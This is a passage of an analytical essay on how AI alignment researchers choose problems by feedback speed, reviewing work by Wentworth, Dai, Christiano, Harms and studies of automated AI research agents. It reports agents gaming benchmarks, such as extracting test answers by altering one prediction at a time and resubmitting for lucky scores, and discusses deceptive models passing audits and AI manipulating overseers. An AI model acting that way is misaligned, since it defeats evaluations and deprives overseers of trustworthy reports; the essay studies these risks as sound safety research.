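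Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. The 28 people supplied 30 ideas, or about four per failure. If the agents' ideas were no better than the human ones, and every idea were an independent draw, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four about 97% of the time, and would do so on all seven failures more than 80% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about who has better ideas, but it shows how much a fast, cheap loop helps whoever can run it. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the team paid people $150 an hour.

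The 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction also scored about as well as the 30 that began from one of the human ideas. But in the study by Wen and colleagues, agents did much better when each started from a different broad direction, so the value of human steering seems to depend on the task.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that no program can score. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data differ from what a model was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of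 6.

The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but their judgement was much worse than their engineering. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested a few signals inside its model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would help. One of the original authors called this "proof by example". Steinhardt had warned against this mistake of treating the failure of one implementation as the failure of an approach.

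More feedback would not obviously have helped. An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts through fifteen rounds of revision, raised many of the same criticisms as the human reviewers, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing the research. The reviewer listed the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, so the agents treated all of them as equally important. The reviewer also never saw a good paper, so it may have rejected anything it was given.

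Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues did get similar failures when they repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

### Whether people should move to problems without scores

These results suggest that people should leave problems with scores to agents and work on the rest. The worked example supports this if agents count as researchers. If agents add the equivalent of 800 people to the fast problem, one more person solves 0.05% of it, compared with 0.5% of the slow problem, so the slow problem's advantage grows from twofold to tenfold. Agents would also weaken Perez's reply to Wentworth, because a shortage of people to carry out ideas matters less when agents can do that work for $4 an hour.

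But this assumes that people only do the same work as the agents, when they also decide what the agents optimise. By the earlier calculation of a proxy's value, increasing the number of methods tried from 150 to 1,500 raises the expected quality of what the agents find by about a quarter, while a person who doubles the validity of the score doubles that expected quality.

The agents in Wen and colleagues' experiments found ways to bypass the problem they were supposed to solve. They discovered that the most frequent answer to a maths problem was often the right one, and on the coding task they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also worked out some of the test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. When the team tried one of the best methods on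 a much larger model with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

Chen and colleagues caught less cheating, in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. They had first put a lot of work into their benchmarks, and they describe a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the results. In the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they write that whether a fix works is determined by an objective benchmark rather than a fallible human. Their paper refers more carefully to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". Fallible people chose those benchmarks, so human judgement still affects the result at an earlier stage.

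The reply therefore gives people more reason to change what they do on scored problems than to keep working on them. Searching for a better method is now a poor use of most researchers' time, while building and checking scores is a good one. Feedback on that work is also slow, because although a benchmark produces scores at once, its designers may wait months or years to learn whether those scores tracked anything that matters. For people choosing their own work, fast and valid feedback on a problem becomes partly a reason to give it to agents.

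People are not necessarily good at the work that remains. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is checkable and experts agree, from fuzzy ones, where it isn't clear what counts as a good answer. Human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, and the paper counts two parts of alignment among these: judging what an experiment on a stand-in shows about the real goal, and combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of safety. Experienced researchers' low agreement on proposals fits this worry, although the best AI model in *TASTE* did worse than people.

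Combining evidence can lead to a wrong conclusion even if each result is correct within its limits. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one shared assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is one in five. Agents make this harder to judge because they produce many studies quickly and, as copies of the same model, tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to eventually write their own metrics, and any flaw in a metric would affect all the work that optimises it.

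Beginners have another reason to stay on scored problems. Someone who spends three days on a project that an agent could finish in an hour still gets the same corrections, which are useful whether or not the result is new.

Agents may also lose some of their advantage as the scored problems get harder. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each test needed only about half an hour of training. They expect some failures to appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and they expect researchers to need many such runs to see those failures reliably. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. One remedy they suggest is to find short tests that predict the results of long ones.

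## Which problems the criterion favours

If most researchers look for fast feedback, the field will concentrate on alignment problems that suit short tests, whether or not those problems matter most. Feedback is fast when current models already show the behaviour, there is a clear score, each run is cheap, the test involves one model at a time, and failures appear within minutes. It is slow or missing when failures are rare, delayed or concealed, when people disagree about the goal, or when the harm comes from many institutions acting at once.

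| Feature | Example problem | Effect on feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Favoured** | | |
| Visible in present models | Sycophancy | Researchers can provoke it today |
| Clear score | Jailbreaks | The score is the share of disguised harmful requests that the model obeys |
| Cheap runs | Detecting harmful intent with a linear probe | Training a probe on stored activations needs little computing |
| One model at a time | Prompt injection | A test needs one model and one document with a hidden instruction |
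| Failure within minutes | Reward hacking on coding tasks | The model has cheated or not by the time the task ends |
| **Selected against** | | |
| Rare failure | An agent that sabotages one coding session in 100,000 | Researchers need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
| Delayed failure | An assistant whose behaviour drifts as its memories build up | Each run may take months |
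| Concealed failure | Problem B, the AI that may have altered the gauge | Success and failure look the same |
| Disputed goal | Making AI systems competent at philosophy | Nobody has an agreed set of answers to score against |
| Effects across institutions | AI that lets a few organisations gather most of the power | Nobody can rerun an economy |

The examples about philosophy and power come from *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), the computer engineer Wei Dai's list of risks he has tried to help more people understand. He worries that AI systems that reason badly about philosophy could spoil the safety research they help with, or later lead people into catastrophic mistakes.

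Most real problems have several of these features, which interact. Cheap runs can make rare events practical to study. 300,000 runs cost $3,000 at one cent each, but $1.2 million if each is an hour-long agent run costing $4. Testing models together multiplies the work, since ten models form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

Researchers can also change a problem's features, as they did with concealment when they planted a secret goal in a model, though this somewhat reduces validity.

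### How a field drifts towards easy problems

John Wentworth thinks this drift has already happened. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay, he writes that most AI safety researchers and activists work on easy problems instead of ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He doesn't try to prove this. He says that answering every researcher's defence of their own project would take hundreds of pages, and he spends the essay on how the field got there.

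His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two new researchers of similar training, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the usual name for problem B. Bob spends the same time on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. In other versions she burns out, or her funders notice that she has produced nothing and stop paying her. Bob has some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. He is visibly making progress on something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

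An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose equal numbers of people start on an easy problem and a hard one each year. In any year, a person has a 90% chance of producing visible results on the easy problem and a 10% chance on the hard one. People with visible results stay for another year 90% of the time, and people without them stay 30% of the time. Then 84% of people on the easy problem stay each year, against 36% on the hard one, and the easy problem eventually has four times as many people working on it.

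That calculation leaves out the value of solving either problem. The field would lean towards the easy problem whether it were vital or useless, so we can't conclude from this that researchers have chosen badly. Wentworth acknowledges that, under his selection model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

Alice learned in a few months that her ideas didn't work, about as quickly as Bob learned that some of his did. The model therefore describes selection for visible success, not for fast feedback. This selection would also drive people away from a problem that gives instant feedback if the answer is always no, such as passing the strictest interpretability tests, on which every technique scores zero. By Steinhardt's advice to find out early that an idea fails, Alice's few months would be well spent, but the field would still lose someone who understood the problem when she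 left.

The evidence that funding works this way is mostly anecdotal. One alignment researcher, for example, wrote that they had stopped prioritizing publications and would have done so sooner without short-term grants that required visible progress.

Wentworth applies the same idea to AI companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker tells him that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Another holds a view that might permit racing if interpreted loosely. The executive adopts the second view, and the version that spreads through his company is more favourable to racing than the thinker's own. The company has selected among theories of the problem, and this would happen even if all its researchers were sincere.

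Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. He gives the example of Carol, who is also working on eliciting latent knowledge. She realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors, and wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting them at all. She sees no way to start in the first few seconds, so she recoils and goes back to something easier. She then finds reasons for doing so. She may say that the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that the easier version is still useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers whether the easier work helps, because the people around her treat it as useful.

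As evidence, he cites a workshop where Raemon asked people to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* in one attempt. Participants reportedly kept adding an assumption that made the level simpler, then claimed that the level was impossible without it. That claim was clearly wrong because the levels have solutions, but nobody has a solution to problem B, and a researcher who says it is hopeless for now may be right.

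The main weakness of the recoil explanation is that researchers' stated reasons don't show whether they have recoiled from a hard problem. Wentworth holds that someone who has recoiled will always find a rationalisation, and will find another if argued out of the first. But a researcher with good reasons for taking an easier problem would give some of the same reasons. One reader also doubted that the recoil happens much, since people in the field earn respect for pointing out new difficulties.

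Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree, and have them form a community mostly separate from the present field. He blames student clubs in the effective altruism movement, which he believes attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates who can't find a starting point on the hard problems.

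### Replies to Wentworth

Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who still wants full reverse-engineering, agreed that much alignment work favours easy problems over important ones, but denied that this meant the whole field had gone wrong. He said that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. He compared alignment with AI capabilities research, where he thinks at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, contribute nothing towards AGI, yet AI has improved alarmingly fast. For years, sceptics also said that neural networks only matched patterns and made no progress on real understanding. They had a point about early networks, but larger ones turned out to be big progress. Work on a hard problem therefore doesn't always look like work on its core.

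Wentworth accepted that most work in every field is poor, but complained that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. Gao answered that this was once true of capabilities research too, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone at first noticed the paper on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with model size.

Gao's examples show that a field can recover from bad taste, but that field recovered because larger models visibly did more and the results eventually became hard to ignore. Alignment has no such agreed measure for the problems Wentworth cares about, so a good idea could stay neglected for much longer. The analogy is strongest for work that people can check on present models, which is also where Wentworth's worry applies least.

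Wentworth and Gao were closer on interpretability. Wentworth said that the pressures there don't seem too bad, and that the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as the world seems to have. Their disagreement on that topic is largely about how much time is left. Wentworth was much harsher about four other lines of work that Gao defended, including research on debate and experiments that build small models with a suspected flaw. He called them basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, though he said frightening demonstrations might help politically.

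The reply most relevant to the criterion is that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correctly prioritising tractable problems. The critic who made it voted against Wentworth's essay when readers of the forum LessWrong reviewed its 2024 posts. The critic agreed that AI companies have incentives to believe that alignment is easy, but thought most of the essay was one person with a taste for physics-style theory complaining that other people have different tastes.

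But crowding matters as well as tractability, so the reply may have been right about the first 50 people on an easy problem and wrong about the next 50. Another commenter similarly argued that work on current systems is valuable but far less neglected than theory, so one more researcher would do more good in theory. That argument doesn't depend on either of Wentworth's mechanisms or assume that researchers recoiled from any problem.

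The same critic said that Wentworth was wrong about several checkable things, including the technical background of the researchers who train at MATS, but gave no figures in the review. Ryan Kidd's slides, *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, describe the median participant in the sixth MATS cohort as a 26-year-old master's student who scored 520 out of 600 on a standard coding test. Such a participant is well beyond a typical undergraduate, which counts against Wentworth's picture if he meant people who reach research programmes. But they are also short of a physics postdoc, and may have entered the field through a student club years before. A coding score is also weak evidence of whether someone can find a starting point on problem B. The figures correct a detail of Wentworth's account but don't affect his argument about selection.

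A second reviewer liked the essay's account of streetlighting and recruitment but disagreed with its picture of a good field as one where people face the central problem directly. The reviewer thought people with good research taste can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that the field should perhaps aim for deep scientific understanding instead of solving one problem. On this view, Wentworth and the supporters of fast feedback would both have to revise their positions, since researchers would not choose problems based on a final goal or the prospect of a quick result.

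### Where the effort goes

Headcounts could in principle show whether the field leans towards fast feedback, and by how much. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts about 800 links to the year's work into research programmes. One of these, *Pragmatic interpretability*, comes close to the criterion itself. Its researchers work on concrete problems with lightweight tools and get "empirical feedback from proxy tasks" instead of trying to explain a network completely. The review estimates that the programme has 30 to 60 full-time staff.

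That range is a rough estimate. The reviewers say that they aren't specialists in most of what they cover and that they spent about two hours on each entry. The names on the page include David Chalmers, a philosopher, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, neither of whom works full-time on steering models. One of the listed papers, the planted-goal experiment, has 35 authors, so the total depends heavily on how their time is divided. The page for *Other interpretability* gives the same range and the same names, so adding the two figures would probably count the same people twice.

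*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 600 full-time staff in technical work and 500 in other work such as governance. On those numbers, pragmatic interpretability employs 5% to 10% of the technical field. A commenter thought the analysis missed dozens of organisations, which would make the share smaller. Either way, the programme's size doesn't settle Wentworth's claim that the large majority of researchers are streetlighting. To test that claim, someone would have to sort every programme by how soon it gets results and then judge which of the quick ones are also irrelevant, and people disagree about that judgement.

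Counting papers is easier but more misleading. Under *Evals* (tests of AI systems), the review lists 34 papers on capabilities, 13 on whether models can act alone over long tasks, 11 on what models understand about themselves and their situation, and six on knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Fast feedback inflates counts like these because it lets researchers publish more often. If someone on a fast problem writes three papers a year and someone on a slow one writes one every two years, a field with equal numbers of each will produce about 86% of its papers on fast problems. Slow problems will then look neglected to anyone who judges the field by its output, even though half its researchers work on them.

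The review also notes that capability tests usually take few samples from a vast space of possible behaviour, so they are likely to miss rare failures.

### Cancer trials

Economists have measured a similar drift in medicine, where the value of the neglected work is easier to estimate. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines how the length of clinical trials affects which cancer treatments companies develop.

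Regulators have often wanted evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so a trial takes longer when its patients survive longer. A company can test a drug for late-stage cancer fairly quickly, because many of the patients will soon die with or without it. Testing a drug for early-stage cancer takes years more, and testing one that prevents cancer takes longer still. Companies usually file for a patent before trials begin, and a US patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. A drug that takes five years to test and approve therefore has 15 years of protected sales, while one that takes 15 years has only five.

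Budish, Roin and Williams found less private research where patients survive longer. They considered two possible causes, the fixed patent term and companies' impatience about distant profits. The greater urgency of late-stage disease could also produce this pattern. But the pattern was weaker in publicly funded trials, which suggests that private companies' incentives account for part of it.

Companies also invested more in blood cancers than in other cancers with similar survival times. For blood cancers, regulators have long accepted surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for survival, such as whether cancer cells have disappeared from the blood and bone marrow. Trials can therefore finish long before anyone knows how long the patients will live. Budish and his colleagues judged that the current arrangement causes a large loss of life, and they saw wider use of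 valid surrogates, research subsidies and changes to patents as remedies.

For alignment researchers, the end of a four-month fellowship, a one-year grant or a job search works somewhat like the expiry of a patent, because they gain little from a project that takes longer. If such deadlines cause the drift in alignment, funders can reduce it by offering longer grants that don't require early results, without persuading anyone to change their taste. This is a more modest remedy than recruiting physicists instead of the field's usual recruits, and funders could try it on a small scale.

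Proxy tasks in alignment play the same role as surrogate endpoints in cancer trials, but they are harder to check. Cancer researchers eventually learn how long patients survived, so they can find out that a drug cleared the marrow without lengthening life. Alignment researchers who use today's models as a surrogate for superhuman ones have no later data to check against, and they may not get any until the answer matters. The cancer study could also add up the losses from the drift towards quicker research in years of life. Nobody can yet measure how much safety the field loses by leaving a slow problem alone. The study is therefore evidence that waiting time affects where researchers put their effort, but not evidence of how far alignment has gone wrong.

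### Legible and illegible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a November 2025 post, Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, so that they are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while the problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may go ahead with a release without noticing it. He treats the two categories as a simplification of a spectrum.

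Legible problems often have fast feedback, but some problems have only one of these properties. A leader easily understands the danger of an AI that sabotages one coding session in 100,000, though testing for it is slow. Experiments on Problem A are quick, but a leader who sees a perfect test score has no reason to suspect anything.

Dai draws a stronger conclusion than Wentworth. If leaders won't release an AI until the legible problems look solved, then solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Work on legible problems could therefore do net harm. Suppose a year of such work prevents three units of harm but brings the release forward by a week, and losing a week of work on the illegible problems adds five units. The year's work then causes two units of net harm.

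Dai also thinks that problems illegible to leaders are more likely to be illegible to researchers and funders, and hence neglected. His main example of a problem that is still illegible is AI competence at philosophy. Because few people work on such problems, each additional person counts for a lot. Dai thinks these people should usually spend their time making the problem legible. He considers this almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

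This argument assumes that leaders are willing to wait until legible problems are solved. One commenter doubted it, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders go ahead regardless, solving a legible problem prevents harm without speeding anything up. Making a hidden problem legible also loses most of its value, since leaders who ignore obvious problems will ignore a newly obvious one. The commenter also suggested that legible problems may mostly be the important ones, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce people to less important problems.

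In a footnote, Dai records an older objection from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that a less legible problem may depend on more legible ones. For instance, researchers may need to learn how to align current models before they can attempt to align much more capable ones. Dai replies that Christiano should ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Wentworth, commenting on the post, worried less about timing. He thought that the ways people make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

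Fast experiments can serve Dai's purpose when they reveal a hidden problem. For example, showing that a model behaves worse when it no longer recognises a test gives leaders a measurement of a problem that few of them would have thought of. Dai argues that the value of further work on that problem can then fall quickly, even below zero if other hidden problems remain, and he urges people to move on instead of following their momentum. At that point the problem also has a metric, an audience and willing funders, so someone choosing by feedback speed would be most inclined to join.

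## Problems that trial and error may not reach

Dai worries about problems that company leaders can't see. John Wentworth had already made a broader argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), that the problems most likely to kill people are the ones trial and error can't fix. By iterative design he means the normal engineering habit of building something, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and repeating. He reasons in three steps:

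1. If iterative design can handle AI alignment, humanity probably survives, because people will see the problems and fix them, or at least avoid making them worse.
2. So if AI does kill everyone, it will generally be because iterative design failed for some reason.
3. People who want to reduce the risk should therefore mostly work on the cases where it fails.

Arithmetic supports the second step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that iterative design has a 60% chance of being able to handle alignment, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it can and 70% if it can't. The total risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 70% = 31%, and 28 of those 31 percentage points come from the cases where iteration fails.

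The third step also assumes that extra work on the easy cases would add little to what would happen anyway, and that work on the hard cases can do some good. The essay doesn't argue for either assumption, and most objections to the essay are about one or the other.

### How the loop breaks

Wentworth mentions two widely discussed failures before turning to ones he thinks are more robust. One is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities, which means the first system to make the jump has to be designed correctly on the first try. The other is deception, where a system with goals of its own behaves well so that nobody corrects it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test scores were a milder, related case, though nobody has shown that the model intended to deceive.

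Wentworth's main example of a more ordinary failure is a software executive who pays developers for changes that reduce the error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that add more. The developers stop writing code that reports errors, so the software fails silently. The dashboard looks better, but customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works the same way. It removes the problems that human raters notice and favours behaviour whose faults they systematically overlook. This can happen even with a model too weak to scheme. He calls RLHF uniquely terrible among alignment methods because it is the only one he knows that makes problems less visible.

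Real organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived, which might suggest that the argument overstates the danger. Wentworth answers that humanity has survived only because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works as promised, and the owner shares the plans online. The owner never asked whether anyone could easily turn it into a bomb, and no amount of testing it as a generator would have led them to ask.

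An AI could suggest which questions to ask, but people may be unable to judge its suggestions. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. If one AI warns that the powder will explode and another claims that the process is a ritual that lets the enemy see distant places, the lord knows too little to tell which is right. He could try the recipe, but he would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an AI he has no reason to trust. Hiring an expert is similarly difficult, because people who know little about a field struggle to tell good practitioners from bad ones.

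His historical example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, and the damage to people's intelligence and temper appeared only after decades of widespread use. Laboratory tests could not have revealed it. But lead was already known to be poisonous, so people had reason for concern before there was data on the harm.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes the failure Wentworth considers most fundamental. It contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her. Someone can try many ways of persuading Bob and keep whatever works, but trial and error can't show whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime.

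Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can search a vast number of strategies for ones that improve whatever people can measure. Companies might profit by manipulating their customers, and police forces might reduce complaints by suppressing them. People could fix the measures for a while, but eventually the fixes would become too complicated for human reasoning and would themselves need trial and error. People would also be getting richer for some of this time, so there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

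One reader doubted that AI systems would favour easily measured goals so strongly. The reader expected developers to train them to reason well on tasks with short feedback loops and then apply that skill to tasks with longer loops. Such training may enable an AI to help Bob, but developers would still need a way to check that it was helping him and not persuading him.

Christiano also describes a more abrupt ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence, and these would do well on almost any training objective, because doing well is a good way to gain influence. He adds that people may not respond without a clear warning, and that if they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized failure. Fast feedback helps people fix small failures, so it could remove some of the evidence that would have alarmed them.

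The table matches each failure to the properties of feedback it damages. The matching is a judgement and not part of either essay.

| How the loop breaks | Property damaged | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt gains in ability | Validity | Results on the weaker system may not hold for the stronger one, and a fatal failure leaves no next try |
| Deception | Validity | A deceptive system and an aligned one get the same score |
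| Training that hides problems | Richness, then validity | Error reports disappear, and a clean record stops being good evidence |
| Not knowing what to ask | Richness | A test of one question leaves the others open |
| Long delay | Speed and noise | The harm takes decades and is small beside ordinary differences between people |
| Goals nobody can measure | Validity | The measurable target drifts away from the real one |

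Only the leaded petrol case is mainly about the speed of feedback. In the other five, researchers could still get quick results and be badly misled by them, so choosing problems with fast feedback offers little protection.

### How much iteration is enough

One critic objected in the comments that iterative design can work to varying degrees. The critic argued that RLHF partly fixes problems and partly hides them, so the question is whether its net effect is enough for people to survive. In the critic's view, Wentworth had divided the possibilities into worlds where iterative design works and worlds where it fails, and so had ruled out in advance that RLHF could move anyone from one kind to the other.

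A plan from Anthropic's alignment researchers illustrates the dispute. Under it, developers audit a model with many methods during training. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause, rewind training and try again. They repeat this until the model seems well aligned, or until they keep failing in consistent ways and have to change plans.

Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of producing an aligned model, a 70% chance of an openly misaligned one and a 10% chance of a deceptive one. Suppose too that audits pass every aligned model and catch 90% of the openly misaligned ones but none of the deceptive ones. Out of 100 attempts, 37 models pass on average, of which 20 are aligned, seven are openly misaligned and ten are deceptive. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will therefore get an aligned one 54% of the time instead of 20%. However, the misaligned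 models that pass are harder to detect, because 59% of them are deceptive, compared with 13% of the misaligned models that training produces.

If developers train against the audit itself, a smaller share of the models that pass will be aligned. If this training turned half of the openly misaligned models into deceptive ones, the share would be only 29%.

Wentworth replied that borderline cases, in which a little more iteration would decide the outcome, are too rare to matter. Suppose that the iteration needed lies somewhere between 0 and 100 units, that companies will do 40 anyway, and that alignment researchers can raise this to 50. The researchers make the difference only if the amount needed is between 40 and 50. If every amount is equally likely, the chance of that is 10%. But if there is a 48% chance that the amount is below 20 and a 48% chance that it is above 80, with the remaining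 4% spread evenly in between, the researchers make the difference less than 1% of the time.

Nobody has data on how much iteration is needed. Wentworth's best support is that the uncertainty may be enormous. If the amount needed could be anything from one unit to ten billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, 25% more iteration would add only about one percentage point to the chance of having enough. But he also told the critic that iteration will almost certainly fail outright, a view he bases mainly on the intuitions behind his examples. The critic pointed out that Wentworth takes the most important example from an essay by Christiano, who is much less pessimistic.

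In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith takes a position closer to the critic's. He thinks the aim should be to improve humanity's ability to handle the problem at the margin, not to guarantee safety no matter how hard the problem turns out to be, a guarantee that may be impossible.

### What companies would do anyway

Wentworth also argued that AI companies improve their products through iteration without any help from alignment researchers. Customers find faults, engineers file bug reports, companies pay testers, and developers collect the bad cases and train the model not to repeat them. He concluded that extra research on RLHF adds almost nothing, even if RLHF works.

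Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, lends this some support in *Success without dignity*, where he notes that AI companies have reasons besides fear of catastrophe to invest heavily in accurate feedback for their models. Wentworth's general rule is also sensible. Doing slightly more of what everyone already does is seldom the best use of a person's time, which is the neglectedness argument.

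Companies fix only the faults that they or their users notice and dislike. Users who enjoy flattery won't report it as a fault, and a company's routine tests won't expose a model that recognises when it is being tested. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and that practical failures therefore won't force them to solve it until it is too late.

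Wentworth could answer that this is his point, because problems that customers miss are ones on which iterative design fails. But another commenter distinguished iteration on problems that appear in real use from iteration on carefully built test cases, and the second can succeed where the first fails. Researchers who plant a hidden goal in a model and try to find it are doing the second kind, and no customer complaint would have prompted them to start. Wentworth says that making hidden problems visible enough to iterate on is one of the main approaches, and the central reason interpretability is valuable. On that reading, his argument counts against polishing products but supports a good deal of fast experimental work.

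### Learning before the first critical try

Christiano's 2022 post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thinks that humanity will probably fail to align powerful AI. The two agree that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time that a failure would be irreversible. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating this with the much stronger claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier failures. Before that try, researchers can make progress on toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions that they can't yet answer.

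Christiano thinks researchers lack anything that forces them to finish or clearly shows which of their analogies are right. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. He also disputes that deception would prevent people from studying everything else, arguing that they can work on deception in advance. If they fail, the remaining problems make no difference, and if they succeed, they can see the remaining problems and study those too.

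Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that researchers have encountered inner misalignment, in which a model acquires a goal its developers didn't intend, and have begun to find ways to reduce it. But he doesn't think they have encountered the problems that could make it hard to solve. One is that a sufficiently large model might become misaligned from its initial training alone. In early 2024 he put the chance of this becoming a catastrophic problem at 5–10%. Researchers may still be able to produce this kind of misalignment deliberately before it arises by accident.

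Researchers can also restate a problem to make it easier to iterate on. Christiano describes one way in *My research methodology*. He looks for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in severe misalignment, rather than trying to predict how neural networks will generalise. One good story is enough to reject a method, so he expects researchers can potentially iterate much faster. He admits the standard is much higher and may be impossible to meet. A reader of Wentworth's essay gave problem B as an example, because researchers have put it in a form that lets them propose toy solutions and look for counterexamples. But a method can survive because nobody thought of the story that would rule it out, just as nobody thought to ask about the bomb.

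### One imagined AI

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, applied Wentworth's list to one hypothetical system. He proposes training an AI to accept correction as its only goal, an approach called Corrigibility as Singular Target. In October 2025 he told Wiblin that stopping the race to superintelligence matters most, and he offers his proposal as a risky fallback. Wentworth had cited his own 2022 essay to Harms as a reason existing training methods can't produce such an agent. In the discussion *Any corrigibility naysayers outside of MIRI*, Harms said their main disagreement was whether iteration can repair an agent that accepts correction only imperfectly.

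In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Harms imagines an AI called Yunna with the abilities of about a thousand fast, cooperative people with IQs of 150. It reasons in words that people can read. Its developers control how many copies run, inspect its internals, set traps for it and train it on a huge number of examples of accepting corrections, some of them mistaken. Harms and Wentworth agree that trying to improve Yunna step by step until it was fully corrigible would probably fail. They disagree about whether anyone can be sure of that in advance.

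Harms goes through the failures one by one. For instance, the AI, Yunna, might learn to produce text about how corrigible it is and slowly manipulate its overseers without planning to. But he thinks that careful observers could notice a jump in ability and stop, and that training an AI to report its own faults would work against deception. He worries most about confusion over what corrigibility means. To address this, he hopes to pass the AI's philosophical arguments through paraphrasing programs that strip out persuasive wording, then give them to a panel of sceptical people.

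He then makes a rough estimate. He groups the failures into three, and puts the chance that each one brings disaster at 25% for sudden jumps, 50% for deception and 70% for confusion. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

He calls this thinking out loud. The same three numbers are compatible with anything from 0% to 30%, depending on how far the failures tend to occur together. They are still useful for comparing problems:

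| What research achieves | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% |
| Halves the risk from sudden jumps | 13% |
| Halves the risk from deception | 17% |
| Halves the risk from confusion | 24% |

By Harms's figures, reducing confusion about the goal brings the greatest gain, but quick experiments are least useful for this. Halving the risk from that confusion may also be much harder than halving the other risks.

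Wentworth replied that training selects only for outputs, so Yunna could learn to write as if it had searched its own mind for schemes without doing so, much as people and current models settle on an answer and then invent an account of how they reached it. Harms compared the situation to teaching algebra, where a student who passes harder and harder tests with the teacher out of the room gives growing evidence of understanding, though some doubt always remains.

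Wentworth rejected the whole approach of measuring something observable as evidence about something hidden. He said that in practice people misunderstand how the two are related, so they are as likely to change their minds in the wrong direction as in the right one, and would do better to ignore the observation. In the earlier calculation of a proxy's value, this means the correlation r is as likely to be −0.3 as 0.3, so the expected gain is zero however many methods researchers try.

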